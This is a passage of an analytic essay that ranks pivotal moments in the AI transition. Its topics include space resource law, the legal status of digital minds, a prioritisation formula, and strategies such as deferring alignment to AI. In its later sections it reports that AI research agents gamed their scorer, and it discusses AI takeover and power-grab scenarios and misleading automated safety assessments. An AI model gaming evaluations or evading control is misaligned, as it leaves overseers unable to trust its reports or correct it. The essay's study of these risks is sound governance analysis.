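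The comparison with fishing fails at a large scale. A crew that catches a tonne of cod leaves the ocean for others, but a company that dismantled a small asteroid would leave nothing, and collectors around a star could take all its light. If officials applied the extraction rule at that scale, the ban on owning a star would mean little. The Moon Agreement of 1979 was meant to prevent this by requiring its members to set up an international regime for lunar resources once mining became feasible, but the United States, the Soviet Union and China did not join.

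### UNISPACE IV

Diplomats have proposed holding a UN conference, UNISPACE IV, in Vienna in 2027 to mark the treaty's 60th anniversary. In 2025 the UN's Deputy Secretary-General, Amina Mohammed, said the conference "could shape the next 60 years of global space governance", according to a post by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs.

By the middle of 2026, states had not yet agreed to hold the conference. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, describes the June session of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), the UN body responsible for the proposal. Many members supported holding the conference in 2027, but they didn't reach consensus. Austria offered significant funding as host, but a shortfall remained. The committee also couldn't adopt its report, so it had no agreed agenda for 2027. A UN cash shortage had cut the session to seven days, and some documents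 appeared only on the last afternoon.

Members also argued over the term "developing countries", which the United States rejected and China and several others insisted on keeping. Such disputes can block any decision because COPUOS works by consensus and now has 110 members. If each member had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, the proposal would pass only about a third of the time.

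The chair proposed settling the conference's aims, date and funding through a silence procedure, which adopts a proposal unless a member objects by a deadline, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 858th meeting* (2026). Italy would then submit the outcome to the General Assembly in the autumn. Russia supported this plan, and China repeated its support for the conference. It is unclear whether the procedure produced a decision. WAM's *UAE reaffirms commitment to international cooperation, space sustainability at UN* (2026) reports that the Emirates promoted work on two modest recommendations in the Assembly's early November debate on space, one on contact points for satellite operators and one on sharing orbital data.

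A conference would probably not produce major new agreements even if it took place on time. The aims in UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV negotiating document vers. 08.05 final* include faster progress on "frameworks or coordination mechanisms" for space traffic, lunar activities, debris and space resources. Earlier UNISPACE conferences, in 1968, 1982 and 1999, ended in recommendations rather than treaties, and COPUOS hasn't completed a treaty since the Moon Agreement. Talks on banning weapons in space have also long been stalled, according to News India Times' *At UNGA, India reaffirms support for a legally binding treaty* (2026).

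States can agree on voluntary rules, as COPUOS did in 2019 with guidelines for sustainable space activities. A working group is now drafting principles on space resources, due in 2027. The principles are unlikely to cover star systems, but they may become the closest precedent for later rules that do.

### What early rules on digital minds would fix

Claims to space resources could depend on the legal status of digital minds. If one of MacAskill's spacecraft carried only an AGI to a star and the AGI built an industry there, the law on AI would determine whether the wealth belonged to the AGI or to whoever had launched it.

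A digital mind is a computer system with experiences or interests of its own, whether an AI system or a working copy of a human brain. Nobody knows whether any present AI system qualifies. If the law lets people own digital minds, the owners will receive everything those minds earn. If the law instead lets digital minds own property, they could accumulate it indefinitely, because they needn't age or retire.

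Copying makes it difficult to give digital minds political rights. In a country with 50 million voters, a company with enough chips to run 60 million copies of one system would control a majority if each mind had one vote. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss this problem in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). A legislature could treat all the copies as one voter, but copies that had spent years apart might disagree as much as siblings do.

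Deleting a digital mind raises a different question from switching it off. If the owner keeps its weights and memories, someone can restart it after a shutdown, but deleting the last copy is permanent.

Early rules on the ownership of digital minds could be unusually hard to undo. Enslaved people escaped, rebelled and testified against slavery, which helped abolitionists change the law. But if companies can choose the preferences of the minds they make, they could train them to be content as property. The minds with the most reason to object would then never object, and their contentment would be poor evidence that the rules were fair. This is an example of MacAskill's broader worry that the first designers' moral opinions could persist in the minds they create.

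### Steps so far, and the risks on each side

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws ruling out legal personhood for AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from marrying, owning property or running companies. It would also make people responsible for harm their AI systems cause, so that companies could not blame their software. Legislators could assign that responsibility without declaring AI nonsentient. If the declaration became law, Ohio courts would have to disregard evidence of sentience, however strong, until a later legislature repealed it.

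Some companies are moving in the other direction. In 2025 Anthropic began a research programme on model welfare, the possible interests of AI systems. That August it let two of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, and in November it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. These commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic has already dropped another one, on pausing development. By contrast, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft AI, argued in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025) that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious, because people would campaign for its rights whether or not it had any experiences.

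Granting AI systems rights too early could cause harm as well as waste effort. If an AI system had a right not to be shut down or retrained, people might be unable to correct one with dangerous goals. A company might also assign its riskiest contracts to an AI that is a legal person but has no money, leaving injured customers unable to collect damages.

Acting too late could be worse if AI systems can suffer. Companies might run billions of them before anyone established that they can, and by then whole industries would depend on owning them. Lawmakers would have to take valuable property from powerful owners, as abolitionists did.

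Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AI systems be allowed to make contracts, own property and sue, because a system that can gain by trading has less reason to fight people. But property would also help a system that did intend to fight.

Preserving weights carries less risk, provided companies guard the copies against theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fits on a two-terabyte drive. The owner can shut the model down immediately if it misbehaves, and people can decide later whether it had interests that matter.

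### Whether precedents bind anyone

Powerful actors often ignore rules they find inconvenient. The Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494 divided newly found lands between Spain and Portugal along a line in the Atlantic, but France, England and the Netherlands founded colonies without regard to it. A state able to settle other star systems could similarly ignore the Outer Space Treaty, or lawfully withdraw from it with a year's notice. A company whose digital workers earned trillions might persuade a legislature to rewrite an old statute about them.

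A precedent can matter without binding everyone. The line that Spain and Portugal agreed on in 1494 left the eastern part of South America to Portugal, which is one reason Brazilians speak Portuguese. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze territorial claims, and the United States and the Soviet Union both respected it throughout the Cold War. An existing rule gives rivals something to agree on without starting from nothing, and makes it obvious when one of them breaks it. This helps most while there are several powers, because a single dominant power could ignore the others' complaints. Antarctica is also an easy case, since nobody has yet found a profitable use for its interior.

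Even if early rules have only a weak influence, they might justify some work now. Suppose the first allocation of star systems would settle 30% of the long-run outcome, and people and AI systems will together do the equivalent of a million researcher-years of work on it beforehand. Suppose the early rules would settle only 0.3%, but receive only 100 researcher-years of work before they become established. If present work were equally relevant to both, then under logarithmic returns an extra year spent on the early rules would be worth 100 times as much as one spent on the allocation. These numbers are invented, but the early rules would have to settle less than a ten-thousandth as much as the allocation to reverse the result. The chance that AI never supplies all that later work matters little here, because settling the stars would require very capable AI.

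Collectors around the Sun would probably give years of warning, because astronomers would see them being built. A legal precedent could come with much less warning, since one small contract can set it. In 2020 NASA agreed to pay the company Lunar Outpost one dollar for a sample of lunar soil, and NASA's head at the time, Jim Bridenstine, presented such purchases as a way to establish that companies may extract and sell space resources. Digital minds might emerge without clear warning, because no accepted test can show when an AI system begins to have interests.

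In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting early to design institutions for both digital beings and property claims in space. Complete legal codes written now would probably need rewriting, but small limits on current rules would not. Diplomats could state that principles on lunar mining don't apply outside the solar system. Legislators could put an expiry date on any law that defines what AI systems are, so that a later legislature must re-examine the evidence. Either change would take one sentence today, but would be much harder to secure once companies had invested based on the broader rule.

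## The six junctures compared

A legislator can add an expiry date to a law on AI personhood with one sentence, whereas a treaty on AI training needs chip monitors that engineers have yet to build. The two guard against losses of very different size and likelihood, so the expiry date isn't necessarily the better use of time just because it is easier. Comparing the junctures fairly requires the same facts about each one.

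| Juncture | What it would settle | Reversibility | Work possible now | Lead time | Best available sign | Likely later attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | The goals of the most capable systems, and who leads | None after loss of control; a company's lead can shrink | Reports on research speed; ways to automate safety research | Months for reports, years for an inspectorate | Share of research that AI leads (26% at Anthropic in August 2026) | High |
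| Command over AI | Who gives orders to AI workforces and armies | Low once AI replaces people who could refuse | Audits for hidden loyalties; purchasing rules | Months for an audit, years for a law | A leader demanding that systems answer to him alone | Moderate, higher after a scandal |
| International agreement | Limits on dangerous AI and shares in its gains | Treaties can lapse; a missed chance may not return | Chip monitors; incident reporting | Years | One state pulling ahead, or open models catching up | High on diplomacy, low on verification |
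| End of the need for labour | Whether rulers still depend on citizens | Good while elections bind governments | Constitutional rights; public shares in AI companies | Years to decades | Labour's share of national income | Very high, mostly on jobs |
| Reliance on AI judgement | Whether officials can check advice or work without it | About a decade to train new analysts | Planted errors; drills without AI | Months for tests, a decade for expertise | Share of planted errors that officials catch | Low |
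| Space and digital minds | Who owns star systems, and whether anyone may own a digital mind | Perhaps none for stars; costly for laws | Limits and expiry dates on early rules | Weeks to draft, years to agree | Collectors around the Sun; no accepted sign for digital minds | Enormous on the final settlement, low on early rules |

The last row combines two different tasks, the final settlement of space and the early rules that may shape it.

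### Rankings on each test

These ranks are judgements based on the evidence for each juncture. A rank of 1 means the highest stakes if the juncture arrives, the greatest tractability (the largest effect from an extra unit of work), or the longest warning time.

| Juncture | Stakes | Tractability | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Command over AI | 3 | 2 | 5 |
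| International agreement | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| End of the need for labour | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Reliance on AI judgement | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Space and digital minds | 1 | 6 | 2 |

Space ranks first on stakes and last on tractability, while reliance on AI judgement ranks the other way round. This is partly because arrangements in space that could last billions of years tend to depend on technology nobody has built, so present work on them is mostly guesswork. Officials' habits of relying on AI are changing now, and a ministry could test them this year, but bad habits in a few ministries would probably determine much less about the long-term future.

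Ranking the junctures by tractability nearly reverses their ranking by warning time, because visible warning signs attract people to a problem. Thousands of economists follow payroll data, so one more adds little, while a newcomer who studied how ministries check AI advice could add a lot.

There is a similar split between importance and ease in AI security. In Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, the most cost-effective priorities are shared basics, such as assessment protocols and ways to respond to incidents. The most important ones tend to need large institutions or governments, and many are among the hardest to carry out.

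### A combined score

The next table applies the scoring formula p × s × n / r, where p is probability, s is stakes, n is the relevance of present work, and r is total work in researcher-years. All the inputs are illustrative guesses, and the scores are in millionths.

| Juncture | p | s | n | r | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command over AI | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 30 | 3–270 |
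| Reliance on AI judgement | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 500 | 20 | 2–180 |
| Automated AI research | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1 | 10,000 | 10 | 1–90 |
| International agreement | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 2,500 | 8 | 0.9–72 |
| End of the need for labour | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 15,000 | 1 | 0.1–9 |
| Space and digital minds | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 0.006 | 0.0007–0.05 |

Two of the figures for r have some published basis. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at about 1,000. Over ten years, they would supply the 10,000 researcher-years in the row for automated research. For command, Hadshar (2025) reports in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the same organisation, knowing of only a few dozen people working to stop a small group from gaining power through AI. The figure of 1,000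 researcher-years for command depends on them recruiting many more.

The products of p and s add up to 0.33. That is about MacAskill's total for all events this century, so these stakes are probably too high. Scaling them all down by the same factor would lower the scores without changing their order.

The ranges assume that each of the four inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the score is typically wrong by a factor of nine. (The upper ends are a little too high, since a probability can't exceed 1.) If the errors also follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is only about a 64% chance that an extra year of work on command is worth more than one on automated research, although its score is three times as high. The chance that command beats labour is about 86%, and the chance that it beats the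 final settlement of space is over 99%. So the formula gives little evidence about the order of the first four junctures but much more about the position of the last.

The early rules on space and digital minds need a separate calculation. They score 3 if we use the same invented figures as before (0.3% of the outcome and 100 researcher-years) and assume that half of present work is relevant. That ranks them above labour and below international agreement, and the final settlement stays at the bottom.

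### Assumptions that reverse the order

Command ranks first mainly because few people work on it. Suppose an executive tried to use AI to seize control of a company and failed in public, and the scandal raised the total work on command to 10,000 researcher-years early enough to be useful. The score would fall from 30 to 3, below automated research and international agreement. If there were a 50% chance of this increase, the average of 1/r would be 0.00055 and the score about 16, just behind reliance on AI judgement.

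The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* gives some evidence that events can change priorities this quickly. Its survey of people who work on national security closed before the 2026 incidents in which companies lost control of advanced models, and one of the people involved is sure that the incidents would have influenced the answers. But training new researchers takes longer than changing opinions.

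If people couldn't win back their leverage after losing it, labour's stakes might double from 0.1 to 0.2, but its score would only rise from 1 to 2. The assumption about r has a larger effect. Most of the 15,000 researcher-years would go on studying employment, and perhaps 500 on lasting protections such as a constitutional right to strike. If those protections would decide half of the outcome, an extra researcher-year on them scores 15, ahead of automated research. If the loss of leverage is also permanent, the score is 30, level with command. The main argument for placing labour near the top is therefore that its most useful part is neglected.

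Automated research moves to the top of the ranking if lock-in is doubtful. If a regime has only a 20% chance of lasting, the score for command falls from 30 to 6 and the score for reliance on AI judgement falls from 20 to 4. This discount doesn't apply to loss of control, so if that accounts for four-fifths of the stakes of automated research, the score for automated research falls only from 10 to about 8. An agreement that prevented loss of control would also keep most of its score.

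### When one juncture decides another

The table lists the six junctures separately, but an early one can determine whether a later one matters. If people lose control of AI, their rules about star systems no longer bind anyone who can reach a star. Cotton-Barratt allows for this by defining p as the absolute probability of facing a problem, which already accounts for the chance of never getting that far. The 0.2 for space could come from an 80% chance that people keep control, multiplied by a 25% chance that they then settle other star systems while the ownership rules are still undecided.

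Stakes need the same care. Suppose people have a 20% chance of losing control, which would leave a future worth 0. If they keep control, they are certain this time to settle space, and the settlement is equally likely to go well, for a future worth 100, or badly, for one worth 60. The average if people keep control is 80, so the expected value is 0.8 × 80 = 64. That is 36 less than the future would be worth if people avoided both dangers.

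Scoring each danger as though the other didn't exist gives too large a total. The expected loss is 20 points from loss of control (0.2 × 100) and 20 from a bad settlement (0.5 × 40), or 40 in all. This is 4 points too high because, in the 10% of cases where people would lose control and the settlement would also have gone badly, the calculation subtracts the same 40 points twice.

The value of working on each danger also depends on the other. Eliminating the risk of losing control would gain 16 points, and so would guaranteeing a good settlement, but doing both would gain 36 rather than 32 because a good settlement is worth more in a future that people control. If the chance of losing control were 60%, guaranteeing a good settlement would gain only 8 points. Pessimists about alignment therefore have a reason to give less weight to work on space, even if they agree with MacAskill about how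 long the first claims would last.

Hadshar describes how several of the six junctures could contribute to the same outcome, rule by a small group. Automated research could give one developer a lasting lead. Workers who are no longer needed couldn't strike, people who rely on biased AI advisers might not notice what was happening, and an early claim on space could make the advantage permanent. Listing permanent rule by a small group under command, labour and space counts the same loss three times. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) makes a similar concession, that AI-enabled power grabs might add little if people dealt adequately with the other problems on its list.

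A dangerous outcome at one juncture may also reduce the danger at another. Hadshar acknowledges that a developer with no rivals would have less reason to skimp on safety. But competing to become that developer could make everyone more reckless, and she thinks the net effect on other risks is unclear.

An international agreement that slowed AI development would give people more time to prepare for the other junctures. Its stakes of 0.08 in the table cover only its own terms, such as how states share the gains. If it also removed a tenth of the expected stakes of automated research, command, labour and reliance on AI judgement, which total 0.23, that would add 0.023 to its own 0.04. Its score would then rise from 8 to about 13, ahead of automated research.

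Some work also helps at more than one juncture. Hadshar points out that alignment audits make it harder for people or AI systems to tamper with a model's goals. If a year spent on audits is as relevant to command and to automated research as the table assumes for typical work, it scores 30 + 10 = 40, more than a year spent on any single juncture. But work that reduces one danger can also increase another. Stronger government oversight of AI companies would make a coup by an executive harder but might make one by officials easier.

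The order in which the junctures arrive may not be fixed either. Forethought suggests that people could speed up the kinds of AI that help them reason and coordinate, so that these arrive before automated research. If that worked, reliance on AI judgement would have much higher stakes than 0.04, because good or bad advice would affect every later decision. With stakes of 0.08, it would score 40 and overtake command.

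### What surveys and published rankings show

Nobody appears to have surveyed experts on these six junctures, but several studies cover parts of the question. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other".

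Respondents disagreed strongly despite the similar medians. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Their median confidence in their answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey is relevant to p × s only for the worst outcomes. It gives no information about tractability or warning, and it is six years old.

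Specifying the scenarios was an advantage, though. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part in a different survey because it asked about human extinction without naming a mechanism. Katja Grace, who led that survey, thinks it is still important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned. A single probability of extinction can help decide how much to spend on AI risk overall, but not which juncture to spend it on.

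*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Westerman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study. It used the Delphi method, which questions experts over several rounds to clarify where they agree and disagree. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds on probability, severity and other criteria. According to MIT Sloan, the risks most likely to cause the most severe harm within five years were dangerous capabilities, competitive pressures, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information.

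Concentrated power corresponds closely to command over AI, and dangerous capabilities include self-improvement. Competitive pressure makes several junctures worse. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery 2026), by one of the study's co-authors, defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The experts judged that, if nothing changes, 18 of the 24 risks each have more than a 10% chance of causing one within five years. But $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output, and a loss of that size would usually leave the long-run future open. A panel asked about the next five years would also have little reason to rate star systems highly.

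80,000 Hours ranks problems by how much good one more person can do, given how many already work on each, which is nearly the same criterion as the formula's. Its current list puts power-seeking AI systems first and extreme power concentration second. It lists digital minds, gradual disempowerment, AI tools for better decisions and space governance as emerging priorities. This order roughly matches the table on command and space, but gives less weight to reliance on AI judgement. The list has no separate entry for international agreement, although it includes conflict between great powers.

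The list has no numerical scores to settle the order of the first two. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* labels that problem "highest priority", and power concentration has the same label. The organisation has also said that, because so few people work on power grabs, joining them might be more important than working on AI takeover. It is "pretty sure" that the order of its list is wrong in some ways.

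The answers also depend on who takes part. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Learning the arguments may have worried people, or worried people may have sought them out, but either way a panel of safety researchers would probably rank the junctures differently from a panel of machine-learning engineers. Hadshar's own field is also unsettled. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a post introducing her profile, lists the relative importance of power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the "intelligence curse" among the things that researchers still don't understand.

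### Why multiplied scores can mislead

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) used the method closest to the formula of any published survey. It invited 515 researchers to rate technical work on AI reliability and security, and 53 rated at least one of the 105 areas. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage) and, separately, that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to give each area a "promise" score out of 25.

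The study of how abilities emerge as models grow came first with a score of 21.25, followed by tests for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities (20.22) and tests for deception and related behaviour (20.19). Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, its score would have fallen to 19.83, putting it third. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional. They left out governance, so the ranking doesn't cover treaties, voting rights or purchasing rules.

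Even with a larger sample, multiplying such ratings would be a problem, because a rating of 5 doesn't mean five times as much importance as a rating of 1. An area with the highest importance would score 5 × 1 = 5 out of 25 even if money could achieve nothing there and its value to a funder were zero. The survey included eight milder cases, areas that were highly important but not tractable with $10 million in two years. Most would probably look better to a funder with a larger budget and more time.

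Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty with a logarithmic scale, on which each extra point multiplies the value by the same factor. They then have to add the scores rather than multiply them. Suppose one problem scores 5 on importance and 2 on tractability, and another scores 4 and 3. Both sums are 7, so the problems are equally promising. Multiplying the scores would give 10 and 12, wrongly favoring the second problem because its scores are closer together.

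The inputs p, s, n and r are quantities, so they can be multiplied, but uncertainty about them causes other errors. Suppose work on command is equally likely to be ten times or a tenth as valuable as work on automated research. The ratio of command's value to automated research's value then averages (10 + 0.1) / 2, or about 5, which makes command look better. The inverse ratio also averages about 5, which makes automated research look better. Cotton-Barratt warns against averaging ratios like this in a footnote. The right method is to average the value of each kind of work and then compare the averages.

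Multiplying averages also gives the wrong answer when the inputs are correlated. Suppose a juncture is equally likely to develop in public or in secret. In public, it has an 80% chance of arriving (p) and would attract 10,000 researcher-years of work (r). In secret, it has a 20% chance of arriving and would attract 1,000. The average p is 0.5 and the average 1/r is 0.00055, which multiply to 0.000275. The true average of p/r is 0.00014, about half as much, because the juncture is most likely to arrive when many other people are working on it. This error is probably largest for automated research and labour, where the signs are public.

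Anyone can also raise a score by dividing a problem until few people work on the part that remains. The calculation for labour did this when it separated lasting protections from the study of employment. This was fair only because the calculation also halved the stakes, and the choice of a half was a guess. If the protections would decide a thirtieth of the outcome, their score falls from 15 to 1, the same as for labour as a whole.

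## How strategists would divide preparation

Few strategists publish figures for probability, stakes, relevance and total work, but their advice implies views about all four. Six positions cover most of the debate. The positions differ most on total work (r), because AI systems may end up doing nearly all of it.

### Solve alignment and defer the rest

Some AI safety researchers want to build AI systems trustworthy enough to replace human safety researchers, then leave those systems to align far more capable ones. People can also defer every other problem to AI. If superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over, and no other preparation will have mattered. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve the rest, so only alignment seems worth working on now.

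In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, considers partial deferral, in which people trust AI fully with some tasks while guarding against it on others. It expects this to be important well before anyone defers to AI on everything.

On the illustrative scores used to compare the six junctures, an extra year of work on command over AI scores 30 and one on automated research scores 10. If aligned AI systems raised the total work on command from 1,000 researcher-years to a million, its score would fall to 0.03. But if there were a one-in-three chance that their help came too late, its expected score would be about 10, the same as automated research. So on these numbers, a strategist who defers work on command in favor of automated research has to be at least two-thirds confident that help will arrive before anyone seizes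 control of the AI systems that would provide it.

Handing decisions over to AI could itself also be a juncture. A Forethought newsletter essay discusses the worries that letting AI make major moral decisions would enable power grabs or cause lock-in.

### Can AI systems do alignment research?

Deferral is more plausible if AI systems can already do some of this research well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study published in August 2026. The study covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, use it on a small open model for about 30 minutes, send the result to a separate program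 for scoring, and post what it had learned for the others to build on.

A method's score is the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closes. For example, raising honest answers from 40% to 85% closes 45 of the missing 60 points, or 75%. Chen and colleagues combined several tests with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on the third scored zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

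The agents' best methods beat the untrained model on a hidden test for all ten failures. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better on almost every measure in an audit designed to provoke bad behaviour in multi-turn conversations.

Chen and colleagues then asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on a method. The researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while ideas from six researchers closed 20%. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

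This comparison gives the agents an advantage. The researchers had one attempt and got no feedback, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 tries. If 150 equally good methods each had a random scoring error of about three points, the top scorer would look about eight points better than it was. That is far too little to explain the 65-point gap on deception, but the researchers' lack of feedback might explain much of it. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They found that agents did no better when they started from a human idea, which is some evidence that the agents didn't need human guidance.

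One experiment came closer to what deferral would require. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, that version scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the same ten failures. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are also just two points apart on Epoch AI's capability index, while deferral would need a long chain of such steps.

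A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score, copying the format of a test or disguising a banned plan. None of these attempts became a reported method. But the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks that the model can't recognise, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an earlier Anthropic experiment, reports that agents recovered 97% of a performance gap and also found ways to game the scoring.

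The study's first title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which is more accurate. Researchers already had tests for all ten failures, and an agent needs a way to measure a score before it can improve it.

The main concern of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute, is that AI agents doing alignment research could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment without intending to deceive anyone. Someone has to judge whether tests on today's models reveal anything about a stronger one, and no benchmark measures how good that judgement is. If developers train agents to win human approval, the agents will learn to avoid the mistakes that people notice and keep the ones they don't. Later experiments expose such errors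 in most sciences, but in alignment people might discover them only after deploying a dangerous system.

Evidence can also look stronger than it is when several results share an assumption. Suppose there is an even chance that a new model is unsafe, and each of five tests has a 20% chance of passing an unsafe model. If the tests are independent and the model passes all five, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 0.03%. But if there is a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets any unsafe model through, it falls only to about 9%. Chen's agents tended to produce similar ideas, and 98% of their methods against flattery used the same basic approach. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* makes the simpler objection that a client who can't judge an expert's work may wrongly think he knows what he is getting.

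The experiment therefore supports deferring work task by task where good tests exist. It is weak evidence for deferring work on treaties or voting rights, where no agent can try 150 versions and keep the best. People could add more by writing tests for failures that nobody can measure yet than by competing with agents on those ten tasks.

### Prepare for what can't wait

In their Forethought paper on the intelligence explosion, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept deferral for some problems. Someone who searches for new medicines by hand just before AI becomes much better at it gains only the time until then. They would prepare now in three cases:

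- The problem arrives before AI can help with it. A human power grab could come early, because people who already hold office need less capable AI to seize control than a rogue system would. If they succeeded, they would control the superintelligence that others had hoped to ask for help.

- The opportunity to act closes before AI can help. States are setting norms on autonomous weapons that could affect how many drones they build later. Politicians and chief executives often stay in their posts for years, so the people who hold them when an explosion begins may keep them throughout it. Bargains that depend on nobody knowing the winner also expire.

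- Work now would bring help sooner or make it more useful. Officials could negotiate confidentiality terms that let them use the best models on sensitive work, and researchers could collect the specialised data that future systems will need. During an explosion, help that came a few months earlier could be worth a great deal.

People could also postpone a problem until help arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System. They would mostly leave nanotechnology and technology that reshapes human preferences for later, though they want a few people to develop expertise in case these technologies affect other problems.

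Their test determines which work counts toward r in the formula. If AI systems do a million researcher-years of work on a law after the chance to pass it has gone, none of that work counts. MacAskill and Moorhouse would therefore keep r small for command over AI and for early rules on space, even if AI labour later becomes almost free.

Almost any advocate can claim that a window is about to close. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse thought major new agreements on outer space were likely by around 2027, but by the middle of 2026 states hadn't agreed to hold the conference. A closing date that keeps moving still justifies some early work, but less than a firm date would.

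### Work on the earliest changes

Forethought's essay on the first type of transformative AI suggests finding out which changes AI will bring first and working on those. It describes three paths and what would be worth doing if people knew which one they were on.

| Path | What happens | What to work on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI changes little until a breakthrough sets off very rapid progress | Automating safety research; perhaps a coordinated slowdown. Leave most other problems to later AI |
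| Turbocharged economy | AI agents speed up business and research, which still needs people, while many workers lose their jobs | Legal and technical rules for agents of roughly human ability; a balance of power among people |
| Epistemics first | AI becomes part of how people find information, decide and coordinate | Ways to tell which AI tools deserve trust; protection against misleading assistants; plans for large-scale cooperation |

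The advice on the last path includes a warning that if AI changes how governments and the public make decisions, plans that rely on today's decision-making may no longer work when they are needed.

Forethought gives two reasons to favour early changes. People in the future can work on later changes, perhaps with a great deal of AI help, but only people today can work on the earliest ones. It is also easier to predict what will happen soon. In the formula, early junctures have a smaller r and a larger n. If work on officials' reliance on AI judgement were fully relevant instead of half relevant, its score would rise from 20 to 40 and it would rank above command.

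Forethought concedes that the first changes may be minor and that some late problems need an early start. It also thinks the silent path gets too much attention because it is easier to picture, though it doesn't call a focus on that path clearly wrong. Events in 2026 don't fit any one path neatly. AI's share of the research at Anthropic rose quickly, while most American firms still didn't use AI. That gap looks a little like the silent path, but the year's break-ins and pauses do not.

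### Stop or slow development first

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue for a halt like the one in MIRI's draft treaty.

Suppose someone thinks loss of control is 90% likely if development continues, and that a halt would remove half of that danger. With the earlier values for relevance (0.5) and total work (2,500 researcher-years), an extra year spent on winning a halt would score 90. If they also think current alignment research has a tenth of its usual relevance because it is unlikely to solve the problem in time, an extra year of it would score 9.

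The ranking depends on how much a halt would achieve. If, because of political resistance, a halt removed only a twentieth of the danger, both kinds of work would score 9. So a critic could accept the 90% figure and still prefer alignment research, by arguing that governments will never agree to a halt or that someone would cheat.

People who agree that progress could be too fast disagree about how to slow it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that faster progress on algorithms now might make a later intelligence explosion more gradual. For instance, if software could become 1,000 times more efficient before reaching its limits, and people found the first tenfold gain, automated researchers would have only a hundredfold left to find. MIRI's proposed treaty would restrict research on algorithms. Bringing the explosion forward makes sense only if people can already control the systems that start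 it, or soon will be able to, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

### Plan for both early and late arrival

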